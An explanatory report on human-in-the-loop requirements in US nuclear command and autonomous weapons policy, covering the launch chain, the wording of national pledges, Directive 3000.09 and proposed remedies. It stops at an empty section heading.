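# Human-in-the-loop requirements in nuclear command and weapons systems, and whether AI can reduce the crew

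## How a launch or strike order passes through people

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a country's nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. The American version has about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). People are involved at several points in these systems. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that all five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have committed to human control over nuclear weapons. For other weapons, American military rules call for human judgment over the use of force.

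Computers have sorted warning data since the 1950s. A newer kind of software, the AI adviser, detects, summarises, predicts or recommends, but has no authority to act. General Anthony Cotton explained its appeal in 2024, while he led US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that if a President asked how to carry out a decision, Cotton would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours.

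Whether such software lets a commander manage with fewer people, or with people who hold fewer powers, depends on what those people do now. The most important are those in critical posts, who can start, pass on, change or stop the use of force. Some inform a decision, some make it and some carry it out.

### The nuclear chain

The American chain developed around the Cold War's worst case, a large missile attack that would arrive about thirty minutes after launch. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the length of each step in minutes. Blair, a former missile launch officer, reconstructed the process from outside government, but his order of events matches the official account in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*.

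| Minutes after enemy launch | Critical post | What the holder does | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Warning crews at STRATCOM and at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command | Report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear missile threat | Informs |
| 4 to 10 | Commanders of NORAD and STRATCOM | Judge the warning; brief the President on threat and options | Informs |
| 10 to 17 | President | Chooses an option, or none | Decides |
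| 17 to 20 | Officers in the Pentagon's command center | Check the President's identity; write and send the order | Executes |
| 20 to 22 | Missile, submarine and bomber crews | Check the order; missile crews unlock and launch | Executes |

The chain starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars, which later track the missile itself. These sensors work on different physical principles, so whatever fools a heat detector should not fool a radar. Confirming an attack with two such different kinds of sensor is called dual phenomenology. On Blair's timeline, however, the call to the President goes out between the fourth and ninth minutes, while radar data arrive only after ten to fifteen. The President may therefore join the conference when only satellite evidence is available.

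Warning crews compare the incoming data, telephone the sensor sites to confirm what their displays show, and pass the result upward. The final assessment combines sensor data with the personal judgment of NORAD's commander. Formally, all these people only provide information, but in practice they can also stop the process, because nobody wakes the President if they report no confidence in the warning.

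*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate inquiry by Hart and Goldwater (1980), shows how often people stop a warning from going further. At that time officers assessed warnings in three kinds of conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference to look at odd data, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference brought in the President. Between January 1979 and June 1980 the duty officers held 3,850 missile display conferences, 147 of them over possible threats to North America. There were four threat assessment conferences in the same period, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

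According to the Congressional Research Service, military leaders advise the President on a nuclear launch, but the President needs no one's agreement, and neither they nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that the Chairman is in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. The President's sole authority owes more to habit than to design. The National Security Council first wrote it down in 1948, and *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) quotes President Kennedy's remark that "history had given him this power" and that logic gave no reason for it.

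To give the order, the President calls the duty officer at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, reads out a code from a card that officials call the "biscuit", and names an attack option. The officer checks the caller's identity but does not judge whether the order is wise, and no other official need take part, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Launch Authority* (2017). The resulting message is about half the length of a tweet and contains a launch time, the chosen option, unlock codes and codes that prove it is genuine. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the duty officer passes the message to STRATCOM, whereas Blair says the Pentagon sends it straight to the crews and STRATCOM repeats it.

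In a launch control center for the older Minuteman II missile, the crew would have heard an alarm and then a coded message over loudspeakers, verified the message, and unlocked a small red safe, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. The Air Force's Wiese writes in *The myth of the big red button* that for today's Minuteman III, two officers must turn keys and switches together, and a launch takes such "votes" from two separate crews. Nobody can disable the missile after it leaves the silo.

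All this assumes an incoming attack. The President may also order the first use of nuclear weapons, in which case there may be no warning for the people in the upper half of the table to assess. The only people who must then act between the President's decision and the launch are the officers who check the code and the crews who launch the weapons.

### A conventional strike

American doctrine for hitting a target that appears at short notice has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Finding means noticing something that might be a target, in drone video or an intercepted call. Fixing means establishing what and where it is, and tracking means keeping it in view while others decide what to do. Sensor operators and intelligence analysts carry out these three steps to inform that decision. AI is already used here in an advisory role. During the 2026 war against Iran, the US military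 used it to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*).

In the "target" step, staff officers match a weapon to the object and estimate the harm to civilians nearby, a military lawyer advises, and a commander with the authority to approve the strike decides whether to do so. In the "engage" step, a pilot, drone crew or artillery battery carries out the strike, although the person at the weapon can often still call it off if, for example, a bus drives into view. In the "assess" step, analysts evaluate the damage and inform the commander, who may order another strike.

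The conventional chain differs from the nuclear one chiefly in that many officers can approve a strike. The people who carry it out can often see what they are shooting at. For weapons with some autonomy, the Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires everyone who authorises or directs their use, or operates them, to follow the law of war.

### In, on and out of the loop

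A person is in the loop when the weapon system "require[s] human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets", a 2012 Pentagon definition according to the Arms Control Association. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A person is out of the loop when the system chooses and attacks targets and no one can intervene.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) compares its own category of "human-in-the-loop weapon", such as an armed drone, with the "semi-autonomous weapon system" in the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which attacks only targets or types of target that an operator has selected. The two categories match only roughly. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the directive's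 2023 revision counts some homing missiles that lock on to their target after launch as semi-autonomous. An operator can therefore select the target of a semi-autonomous weapon but play no part in the last seconds of the attack.

These terms suit one weapon with one operator. A nuclear chain has at least five critical posts, and "a human in the loop" does not specify which of them a human must fill. Two generals on the same panel in 2025 used the phrase differently. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara meant the President, who decides whether to use the weapon, while Major General Ty Neuman meant someone who makes sure that the transmitted data are right. The American pledge is meant to address this ambiguity by covering the President's decision and the actions that inform and execute it.

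### Crew size and decision authority

Even a promise that names every post may not specify how many people should work at each one. Crew size is the number of people on duty at a post or in a team. Decision authority is the recognised power to order, approve, refuse or stop an action. Either can change without the other.

The number of people involved and the powers they hold can change independently. Suppose STRATCOM bought the planning software that Cotton has in mind and cut the staff who draft strike options from twenty officers to ten. (Cotton proposed no such cut.) The ten would do the work of the twenty, the commander would still recommend an option and the President would still choose. Now suppose that a ship's air-defence team of six, who must approve every shot, switches its system to fire by itself unless someone intervenes. All six would still sit at the consoles, but they would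 lose the power to authorise shots and keep only a veto.

Evidence that software can reduce a crew's work does not show that it can take over the crew's decisions, or the reverse. Software may save hours of drafting without being fit to choose among the drafts. A program that identifies aircraft better than any officer may still require as many officers as before to cope when it breaks down. The two changes are not entirely separate, because some powers exist only when two people share them, so a crew of one cannot hold them.

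### The case for human posts

People catch errors that machines make. In June 1980 screens at two American command posts showed Soviet missiles on their way, and within minutes the officers at all the posts had concluded that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they noticed that the sensors themselves showed nothing, that the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and that different posts were seeing different things. Neuman similarly argues that AI output is only as good as its data, so a human must be there in case the data are corrupt. But the human can catch the error only with another source of information to check. An officer who sees only an AI adviser's summary is in a much worse position than the officers of 1980, who had displays fed directly by satellites and radar.

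Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several checks at once because the checks share a source. This nearly happened in the 1980 incident, when a single bad chip in NORAD's communications equipment put false numbers on the screens of more than one command post. Direct reports to each post from the satellites and one type of radar exposed the fault, but data from every other warning sensor reached the posts only through NORAD.

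Automation bias is the human tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, because of too little checking. Researchers have measured it in experiments, and Agahi counts excessive reliance on automated systems among the dangers of AI in early warning. The danger is greater when several people rely on the same source. If three officers all trust the same AI summary, one mistake in it can get past all three, and adding a fourth officer provides very little extra protection.

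A second reason to keep a person in the chain is responsibility, which would matter even if machines made fewer mistakes. A court can try a person who orders an unlawful attack, but not a program. The Arms Control Association notes that even Russia, which objects to writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements, treats the human decision-maker as responsible for the use of force. But someone who has two seconds to approve a recommendation on a screen has little choice and will still be blamed. The argument therefore supports keeping a person with enough time and information to decide much more than it supports keeping a token approver.

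A person can also refuse. American service members must follow orders that are legal and come from a competent authority, which implies a duty to question orders that don't meet those conditions. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to outright refusal. Refusal has less effect further down the chain. According to Blair, the message that reaches a launch crew contains no reasons for the order. Other crews can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. Wiese reports that personnel screening removes officers who seem unlikely to turn their keys when ordered, as well as those who might turn them without orders. The limited power to refuse rests mostly with the few senior officers who speak to the President, and the President is not obliged to consult them.

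Human posts also protect against a single compromised person or machine. The two-person rule guards against one rogue officer. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) also describes split knowledge, under which no individual has enough information to complete critical arming steps alone. Similarly, a hacked program cannot move an order forward by itself at any step where a person has to act.

Lastly, human control may reassure adversaries. A government that suspects that its rival's computers can launch weapons by themselves has a motive to keep its own forces ready to launch faster. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed together in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is doubtful how much this reassures anyone, because the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and, according to the Arms Control Association, are holding no active talks on how to enforce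 the principle.

### The case against them

Missile officers work 24-hour shifts in pairs, according to a Department of Defense feature on one crew. *In Silent Alert* (2013) describes two officers who take turns sleeping while the other runs the console. One had to trick his mind into thinking it was later than it was, and the other could not sleep at all on his first alert. The resulting fatigue is as much a reason to add a third officer as it is to use software, which doesn't need sleep.

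They also make mistakes. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. President Clinton reportedly misplaced the authorization codes for months, and after President Reagan was shot in 1981, the FBI recovered his codes from a hospital trash can, according to Knight-Boyle.

Crews also cost money. The Department of Defense feature shows five pairs of officers leaving for one day's shift, and Wiese describes monthly simulator training, with three days for each of three subjects, on top of continuous reliability screening. This objection applies only to crew size, because taking a power away from an officer who stays at the console saves no money.

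The objection that bears most directly on authority is that human decisions may take too long. Neuman calls speed probably the most critical thing AI has to offer, and warns that the United States will lose if it does not consider AI. Some analysts estimate that the President would have under ten minutes to absorb the warning, review options and decide. Much of that time pressure comes from the option of launching before the enemy's warheads land. The Congressional Research Service points out that a President can wait for better information, because bombers can leave their bases early and submarines may survive an attack. Defenders of prompt launch reply that being able either to launch promptly or to wait strengthens deterrence. Even on their view, faster machines need not mean fewer human decisions. Hays suggests that AI could make warning data clearer, which could leave time for a longer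 conference with more people in it.

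## The nuclear pledge: a human for all actions critical to informing and executing

The most far-reaching promise of human control over nuclear weapons comes from France, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a three-page working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), they promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. They wrote the paper for a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty and listed the promise among nine measures against nuclear risk that they thought the conference could endorse.

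In January 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended a simpler promise that would cover only the launch decision. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission wanted the main nuclear powers to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Under that wording, a person must give the order, but software may do everything before and after it.

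### What the words add

The word "informing" extends the pledge to the warning crews and the commanders who brief the President, and "executing" to the officers who send the order and the crews who launch the weapons.

The word "critical" weakens the pledge somewhat, because the three governments did not define it. On a strict reading, it covers any action where a mistake could change what the President decides or whether the crews carry out the decision. A lax reading would exclude actions where somebody further along could still correct the mistake. Somebody usually can, so hardly any of the work of informing the decision would then count as critical.

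The phrase "control and involvement" is also imprecise. Control suggests that a person can refuse or stop something, whereas an officer who only reads a screen and passes on its contents still counts as involved. The governments promised both, which is better than promising involvement alone.

Read literally, the pledge requires human involvement in informing and executing "sovereign decisions" and assumes that a person makes the decision itself. The drafters presumably thought that too obvious to write down. They also called the pledge consistent with long-standing policy, so it described existing practice and no commander had to change a procedure because of it.

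Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the pledge does not mention AI. The omission is arguably useful, because the pledge applies to any automation, however old, and nobody can escape it by arguing that a program is too simple to count as AI.

The three governments also said, in the same list, that their procedures give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. They did not say how much time is sufficient, and they made no such promise for the crews who inform the leaders.

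### How the American wording changed

The Biden administration repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, with three changes. It promised a human "in the loop" where the working paper had "control and involvement", it named the President as the person who decides, and it covered decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". "In the loop" seems firmer, because the Pentagon's definition requires a person to authorise the action first. But the Pentagon wrote that definition for weapons that attack targets, and it is not obvious what it would mean for an officer to authorise merging two radar tracks.

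American diplomats then tried to spread the strong wording. The State Department put it into the first draft of a political declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons, according to Shanahan. The wording did appear in the "Blueprint for Action", the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The Arms Control Association lists the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan among the states that endorsed the blueprint.

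When Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024, they affirmed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This narrow wording does not mention informing or executing that decision, and it does not legally bind either government.

Congress chose a third version in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets American defence policy. The section begins with a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, which welcomes careful use of AI to secure early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. It then states a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and names three: the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

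Section 1638 keeps "executing" from the 2022 pledge but drops "informing". It lists early warning and planning, which make up much of the informing, as areas where AI could help. This does not contradict the pledge, because AI can advise an officer who stays at the post, but the section does not require the officer to stay. "Should not" is also weak language for a law, and the section sets no penalty or duty to report. The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision ensures final authorisation stays under human control. That reading is generous, because the section protects the human actions that carry out a President's decision but only assumes that a President has made one.

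In May 2026 the Trump administration told the next treaty review conference that the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation, and the administration may well have meant it as one, but the new wording drops "all actions critical to". This closes the loophole left by "critical" but may open another, because the 2022 version requires a person for each critical action, whereas one officer somewhere in the warning process might be enough to satisfy the 2026 version.

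American law has not yet gone beyond section 1638. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2025) lists selected nuclear provisions of the following year's act, none of which concerns AI. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the act for fiscal 2027 that would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The 2026 draft would impose a prohibition where section 1638 says only "should", but it uses the narrow wording and would not cover the actions that inform the decision. The act was still a bill on 8 December 2026, the date on the text of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

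### The other nuclear powers

Russia told the 2026 review conference that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field, with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. This statement covers more than the launch decision, but it does not specify any action that a person must perform. Russia resists phrases such as "meaningful human control" because international law does not define them. The objection has some merit, since the word "critical" in the pledge also leaves much open to interpretation, but it also lets Russia avoid any detailed commitment.

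China's main statement of its own is a November 2025 white paper, which calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for weapons systems to be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. A leader can be responsible for a launch that software prepared from beginning to end, so requiring human responsibility does not by itself require a human role in the steps before a launch.

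India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan has gone further by supporting "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", urging every nuclear-armed state to endorse that principle, and signing up to the strong wording in South Korea. The Arms Control Association, the source for all these statements, records no pledge by Israel or North Korea.

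Britain has made both kinds of promise. Two months before the working paper, its defence AI strategy promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, however Britain used AI in its strategic systems. A Prime Minister who personally gave the order to use them would keep that promise even if software had written the whole briefing.

### Four tasks

The table shows whether each wording requires a person to take part in a task that software could do.

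| Task | Strong wording (2022 working paper) | Section 1638 | Narrow wording (Biden and Xi, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusing sensor data | Yes, if the task is "critical" | No | No |
| Summarising a warning | Yes | No | No |
| Ranking response options | Yes | No | No |
| Turning launch keys | Yes | Yes | Not literally |

Fusing sensor data means combining satellite and radar reports into one picture of what is in the air. It is debatable whether this counts as critical under the pledge. A government could argue that it does not, because computers have merged such data for decades and officers check the result. But an error in the merged picture reaches everyone who uses it, including the officers who are supposed to check it.

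Summarising a warning is a clearer case of an action critical to informing the decision, because a President who joins a conference with a few minutes to decide may learn almost nothing about the attack except what the summary contains. If an AI adviser drafts the summary, the pledge's strong wording requires human control of the draft, but it does not specify whether a person must write the summary, compare it with the sensor data or simply read it aloud.

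Ranking response options is the task closest to the decision itself. The President may pick a strike plan other than the one the software ranks first, but with so little time, the order of the list could easily determine the choice. The narrow wording allows software to rank the options because a human still makes the choice.

The wording that Biden and Xi agreed on also leaves a gap after the decision to launch. Once the President has decided, a machine could turn the launch keys without violating the literal wording. Neither leader is likely to have intended that, and one could argue that controlling a decision requires controlling how others carry it out. American forces don't need to rely on that argument, because section 1638 covers execution as well.

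So the narrow wording protects the President's choice but does not clearly protect a human role in any of the four tasks. Most people on duty in the nuclear chain work at tasks it does not mention.

### What the pledges leave open

None of the pledges specifies how many people must be involved. A government could cut a warning crew from ten officers to one, or have one officer cover two posts, and still have human control and involvement at each post. The two-person rule comes from separate military regulations, which a government can change without breaking its pledges to other countries. The pledges therefore concern decision authority, and a proposal to reduce crew size has to be judged on other grounds.

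They also do not specify what the person must be able to see. An officer who sees only an AI adviser's account of the situation satisfies them as fully as one who also has a direct satellite feed, even though an officer without the feed cannot discover that the account is wrong.

They also don't set a minimum time for checking a machine's assessment. The working paper promises sufficient time only to leaders, which is of little use if the report they receive is bad.

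Saltini and Pan (2024) write in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that there is no simple way to verify these commitments, even if every nuclear state made them. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot observe whether an officer or a program classified a radar track as hostile. A demonstration for foreign visitors would show only that people were at their consoles that day. In 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported in *Nuclear Risk Reduction* that it was unclear whether the United States and China had taken any steps in line with their joint statement.

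### The critics and the reply

Saltini and Pan, two researchers on nuclear non-proliferation, think the pledges may do some harm. In their view, keeping a machine from launching weapons by itself does little to reduce the real danger of an unintended war, because people can still act on a machine's error. Software can report a threat that does not exist, officers under pressure can trust it, and a leader can give the order in good faith, all without any government breaking its pledge. Officers can also distrust a system that is working properly and hesitate. A government that believes it has met its obligations by keeping humans in the loop may neglect these problems. Saltini and Pan call this an "illusion of safety".

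This criticism counts more against the narrow wording than the strong one, which at least requires a person at the point where the software reports the threat. It also doesn't refute the case for human posts that have independent data and enough time to use it.

Shanahan worries about software outside the nuclear system. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to draft an assessment of an enemy's mobilisation. That assessment feeds into another, which feeds into a briefing on nuclear options, and by then nobody at the briefing knows that a model was involved. An enemy could also plant forged video or tailored disinformation for such models to pick up. No pledge covers the analyst, because the analyst's work is not nuclear. In September 2025 Shanahan said language models were too brittle for this work, an objection that weakens as models improve. The problem of hidden influence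 remains, since leaders cannot allow for a source they do not know about.

In the same article, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Six months later, the head of STRATCOM said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. This need not contradict Shanahan, because STRATCOM does much besides nuclear command. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the remark as a warning sign in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He fears that the speed AI makes possible will weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. A President has less control over the decision if software has shaped every plan on offer.

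Supporters reply that a simple promise has value because rivals can agree on it. The record supports this. The American declaration on military AI no longer includes the strong wording, Russia resists detailed formulas, and the one sentence that Washington and Beijing have affirmed together is short. The critics largely accept the point. Shanahan calls the Biden–Xi statement "an important beginning", and also thinks that a country could destabilise a crisis merely by appearing to reduce human oversight of its weapons. A public promise may calm such fears while requiring a country to give up almost nothing, provided that its rival believes the promise.

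That proviso is the weak point of the reply, because the rival cannot check the promise. But a government can use both wordings. It can agree on the narrow one with its rivals and impose the strong one on its own forces, where inspectors and legislators with security clearances can check whether the officers are present and what is on their screens.

### Proposed remedies

Saltini and Pan would judge a command system by its results, an idea they borrow from nuclear power regulation. American regulators used to prescribe particular safety features, and later began to set targets, such as fewer than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. In the regulators' own example, a target requires a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet and lets the designer choose between a rip cord and an automatic device. Requiring a human in the loop is like prescribing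 the rip cord. Saltini and Pan suggest that nuclear states instead agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below, for example, one in ten million per year.

To find out whether a system meets the target, engineers draw an event tree. They start with a fault, such as software that reports a missile that does not exist, and estimate the chance that each safeguard in turn fails to stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fault occurs once in ten years, that automatic cross-checks miss it one time in a hundred, that the officers miss it one time in a hundred, and that the leader acts on it one time in a hundred. The yearly risk from this fault is then

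0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or one in ten million, which is exactly at the limit. But the multiplication assumes that the officers do as well after the cross-checks have failed as they do at other times. If both depend on the same data, a common-cause failure may defeat them together. Suppose the officers then miss the fault half the time. The risk rises to one in 200,000, fifty times the limit, with the same number of people on duty.

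The method could also test a proposed reduction in crew. The important measure is how much removing an officer raises the chance of a missed error, which depends heavily on whether that officer was looking at separate evidence.

The proposed risk target has serious limits. No accidental nuclear launch has ever led to war, so the estimates near the end of the event tree would rest on judgment. Saltini and Pan concede that such methods handle human and organisational failings poorly, and that governments may find they cannot calculate the risk with any confidence. They argue that even this finding would be useful, because it would show how little the existing promises guarantee. Their objection that rules about AI are hard to verify is less persuasive, because a rival could not check an event tree either without seeing the secret system it describes. The target also covers only accidents, so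 it would not capture the value of a person who refuses an unlawful order or whom a court can hold responsible.

Civil regulators have kept some prescriptive rules. They still require layers of safeguards that are unlikely to fail together, and Saltini and Pan want the same for nuclear command. A rule that keeps people at certain posts could be one of those layers.

A second remedy is the fail-safe review, in which a government searches its own nuclear system for ways that a fault, a hack or an unauthorised act could lead to a launch. The review needs no agreement with a rival and doesn't have to produce a single number. Shanahan proposes a very similar process, in which military and intelligence leaders would trace how AI affects every system that touches nuclear decisions, including conventional sensors and intelligence networks, and rank the possible effects from the most likely to the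 most dangerous. Teams playing the enemy would attack the system to find weaknesses. The leaders would have to repeat the work because the software keeps changing. The task is large, since the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems. Shanahan also admits that no simulation can capture the whole nuclear system in a real crisis.

Governments could also limit AI function by function. Shanahan sees little risk in using AI for warhead safety or scientific research, but would consider outright bans where a review finds the combined effects too dangerous. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in June 2026 to ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, which would probably restrict the ranking of strike options. The Senate committee left that ban out of its draft, according to Liang. Such a limit is easier to verify than a promise of human involvement, because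 an inspector can more readily establish whether a program is installed than whether an officer was paying attention. But it would not stop an AI-written intelligence report from influencing the choice of targets. To address that risk, Shanahan would require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

International proposals are more modest. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle into working safeguards. *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* considers a treaty on nuclear command unlikely and proposes a non-binding code modeled on the Hague Code of Conduct for missile proliferation. Such a code could define which actions are critical and what information the person responsible for each must have. Even without inspections, it would give governments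 a common standard for their own reviews.

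## The Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons and the 2026 contract dispute

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, has set a written American standard for human involvement in conventional weapons since 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept that phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023. In 2026, the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, had a dispute over whether a company may demand stricter limits than the law requires.

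### What the standard requires

The directive does not define "appropriate". The judgment it requires may come from a commander rather than the operator at the console, and it may cover the use of force in general rather than each target. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to patrol a stretch of sea for an hour, knowing which kind of ship it attacks and which other ships are nearby. The commander has judged whether to use force there, even though nobody approves the drone's individual shots. Whether that is enough depends on the circumstances and on the officials who review the weapon.

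The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does once they are switched on.

| Class of weapon | What the operator does | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or specific group of targets | Not required |
| Supervised autonomous, in local defence against incoming missiles and similar attacks | Watches and can stop it | Not required |
| Supervised autonomous, in most other roles | Watches and can stop it | Required |
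| Autonomous without supervision | Activates it | Required, with one minor exception |

Semi-autonomous, supervised and unsupervised weapons correspond roughly to a human in, on and out of the loop. Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous depends on what counts as selecting a target. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too general to count, so a weapon sent to attack any tank of that model is autonomous.

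The directive forbids none of these classes, so it does not require a human in the loop for every strike. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it. The 2023 definition drops the word "human", but this changes little because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

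The directive excludes several things, including mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles and cyber weapons. Horowitz told DefenseScoop that other policies govern cyber systems. The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. An AI adviser that recommends targets to a headquarters but controls no weapon would probably be excluded for that reason, even if the staff approved everything it recommended. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

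### Review, testing and training

Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development starts: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, this time with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research. By then, tests must have shown that operators can exercise judgment with the actual equipment and training. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures starts the process again.

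The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. When campaigners asked about reviews in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. Few weapons may have needed a review, or the Pentagon may keep its reviews secret.

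Two smaller groups of weapons are also exempt from the senior review: supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Like the air defences in the table, they must still meet the standard of human judgment and pass the ordinary tests and legal reviews.

Those tests must be realistic and include opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and recheck safety features after software changes. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission.

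The armed services must certify that operators have learned what a system can do and how to exercise judgment over it. The system's controls must show clearly what the machine will do and what the operator has to do. These requirements probably protect human judgment better than the directive's general call for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," because they are specific enough for an inspector to tell when a service has broken them.

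### Why the standard is flexible

The practical case for flexibility is clearest in air defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty missiles approach a ship and its crew has one minute to fire at them. An officer who needs ten seconds to examine and approve each shot can approve six. Four officers working in parallel could approve twenty-four if no two picked the same missile, but that would be too few against forty missiles. If a person must approve every shot, the crew has to grow with the size of the attack, and an enemy can overwhelm it by buying more missiles. An officer who supervises an automatic system does not have this limit, but has much less time to notice a mistake.

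The directive's exemption for "time-critical or saturation attacks" fits this case closely. It covers only supervised systems that defend a crewed vehicle, a crewed ship or a base with people on it, and that target equipment rather than people. Few harmless objects approach a warship at the speed of a missile, so automatic fire is less dangerous there than in a city, though Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

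When the target is a building that will still be there next week, however, the staff have days to examine it and no reason to skip human approval. A single rule for both cases would be too strict for the ship or too lax for the building. The word "appropriate" lets officials require more human judgment when there is more time and more risk to civilians.

But the need to stop a missile salvo doesn't justify everything the directive allows. A rule could require human approval for every strike except in missile defence. The directive instead lets officials approve a weapon that attacks people without human supervision.

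### The case for "meaningful human control"

Campaigners and some governments want international law to require "meaningful human control" over the use of force. They generally mean that a person must understand how the weapon behaves, know enough about the target and its surroundings, and have a real opportunity to decide or intervene. The requirement would apply to how armed forces use a weapon as well as how engineers design it.

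"Meaningful" is about as vague as "appropriate", but it sets a minimum. An appropriate level of judgment over a particular attack could be very low, whereas control that amounts to almost nothing is not meaningful. Such a rule could probably still allow some automatic missile defence, since a crew can control where the system operates, for how long and against what. A weapon that searches for people over a wide area for days would be much harder to justify.

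The two standards also differ in who enforces them. The Pentagon wrote the directive, decides what is appropriate, grants the waivers and can rewrite the text. Human Rights Watch calls the 2023 version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the directive with Human Rights Watch, thinks the directive could even make such weapons easier to develop. That is plausible, because a programme manager who knows which approvals are needed faces less risk than one with no rules to follow. But the reviews can also stop a bad weapon, and because they are secret, it is hard to know which effect is larger.

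Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. In 2023 the Harvard clinic named ten countries that had consistently resisted calls to negotiate a binding treaty, including the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the United Kingdom. The UN talks work by consensus, so any one of the ten could block a treaty there. The ten were investing heavily in military AI. A treaty adopted elsewhere without them would bind few of the armed forces most likely to use these weapons, although it might make the weapons less acceptable.

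### The order to revise the directive

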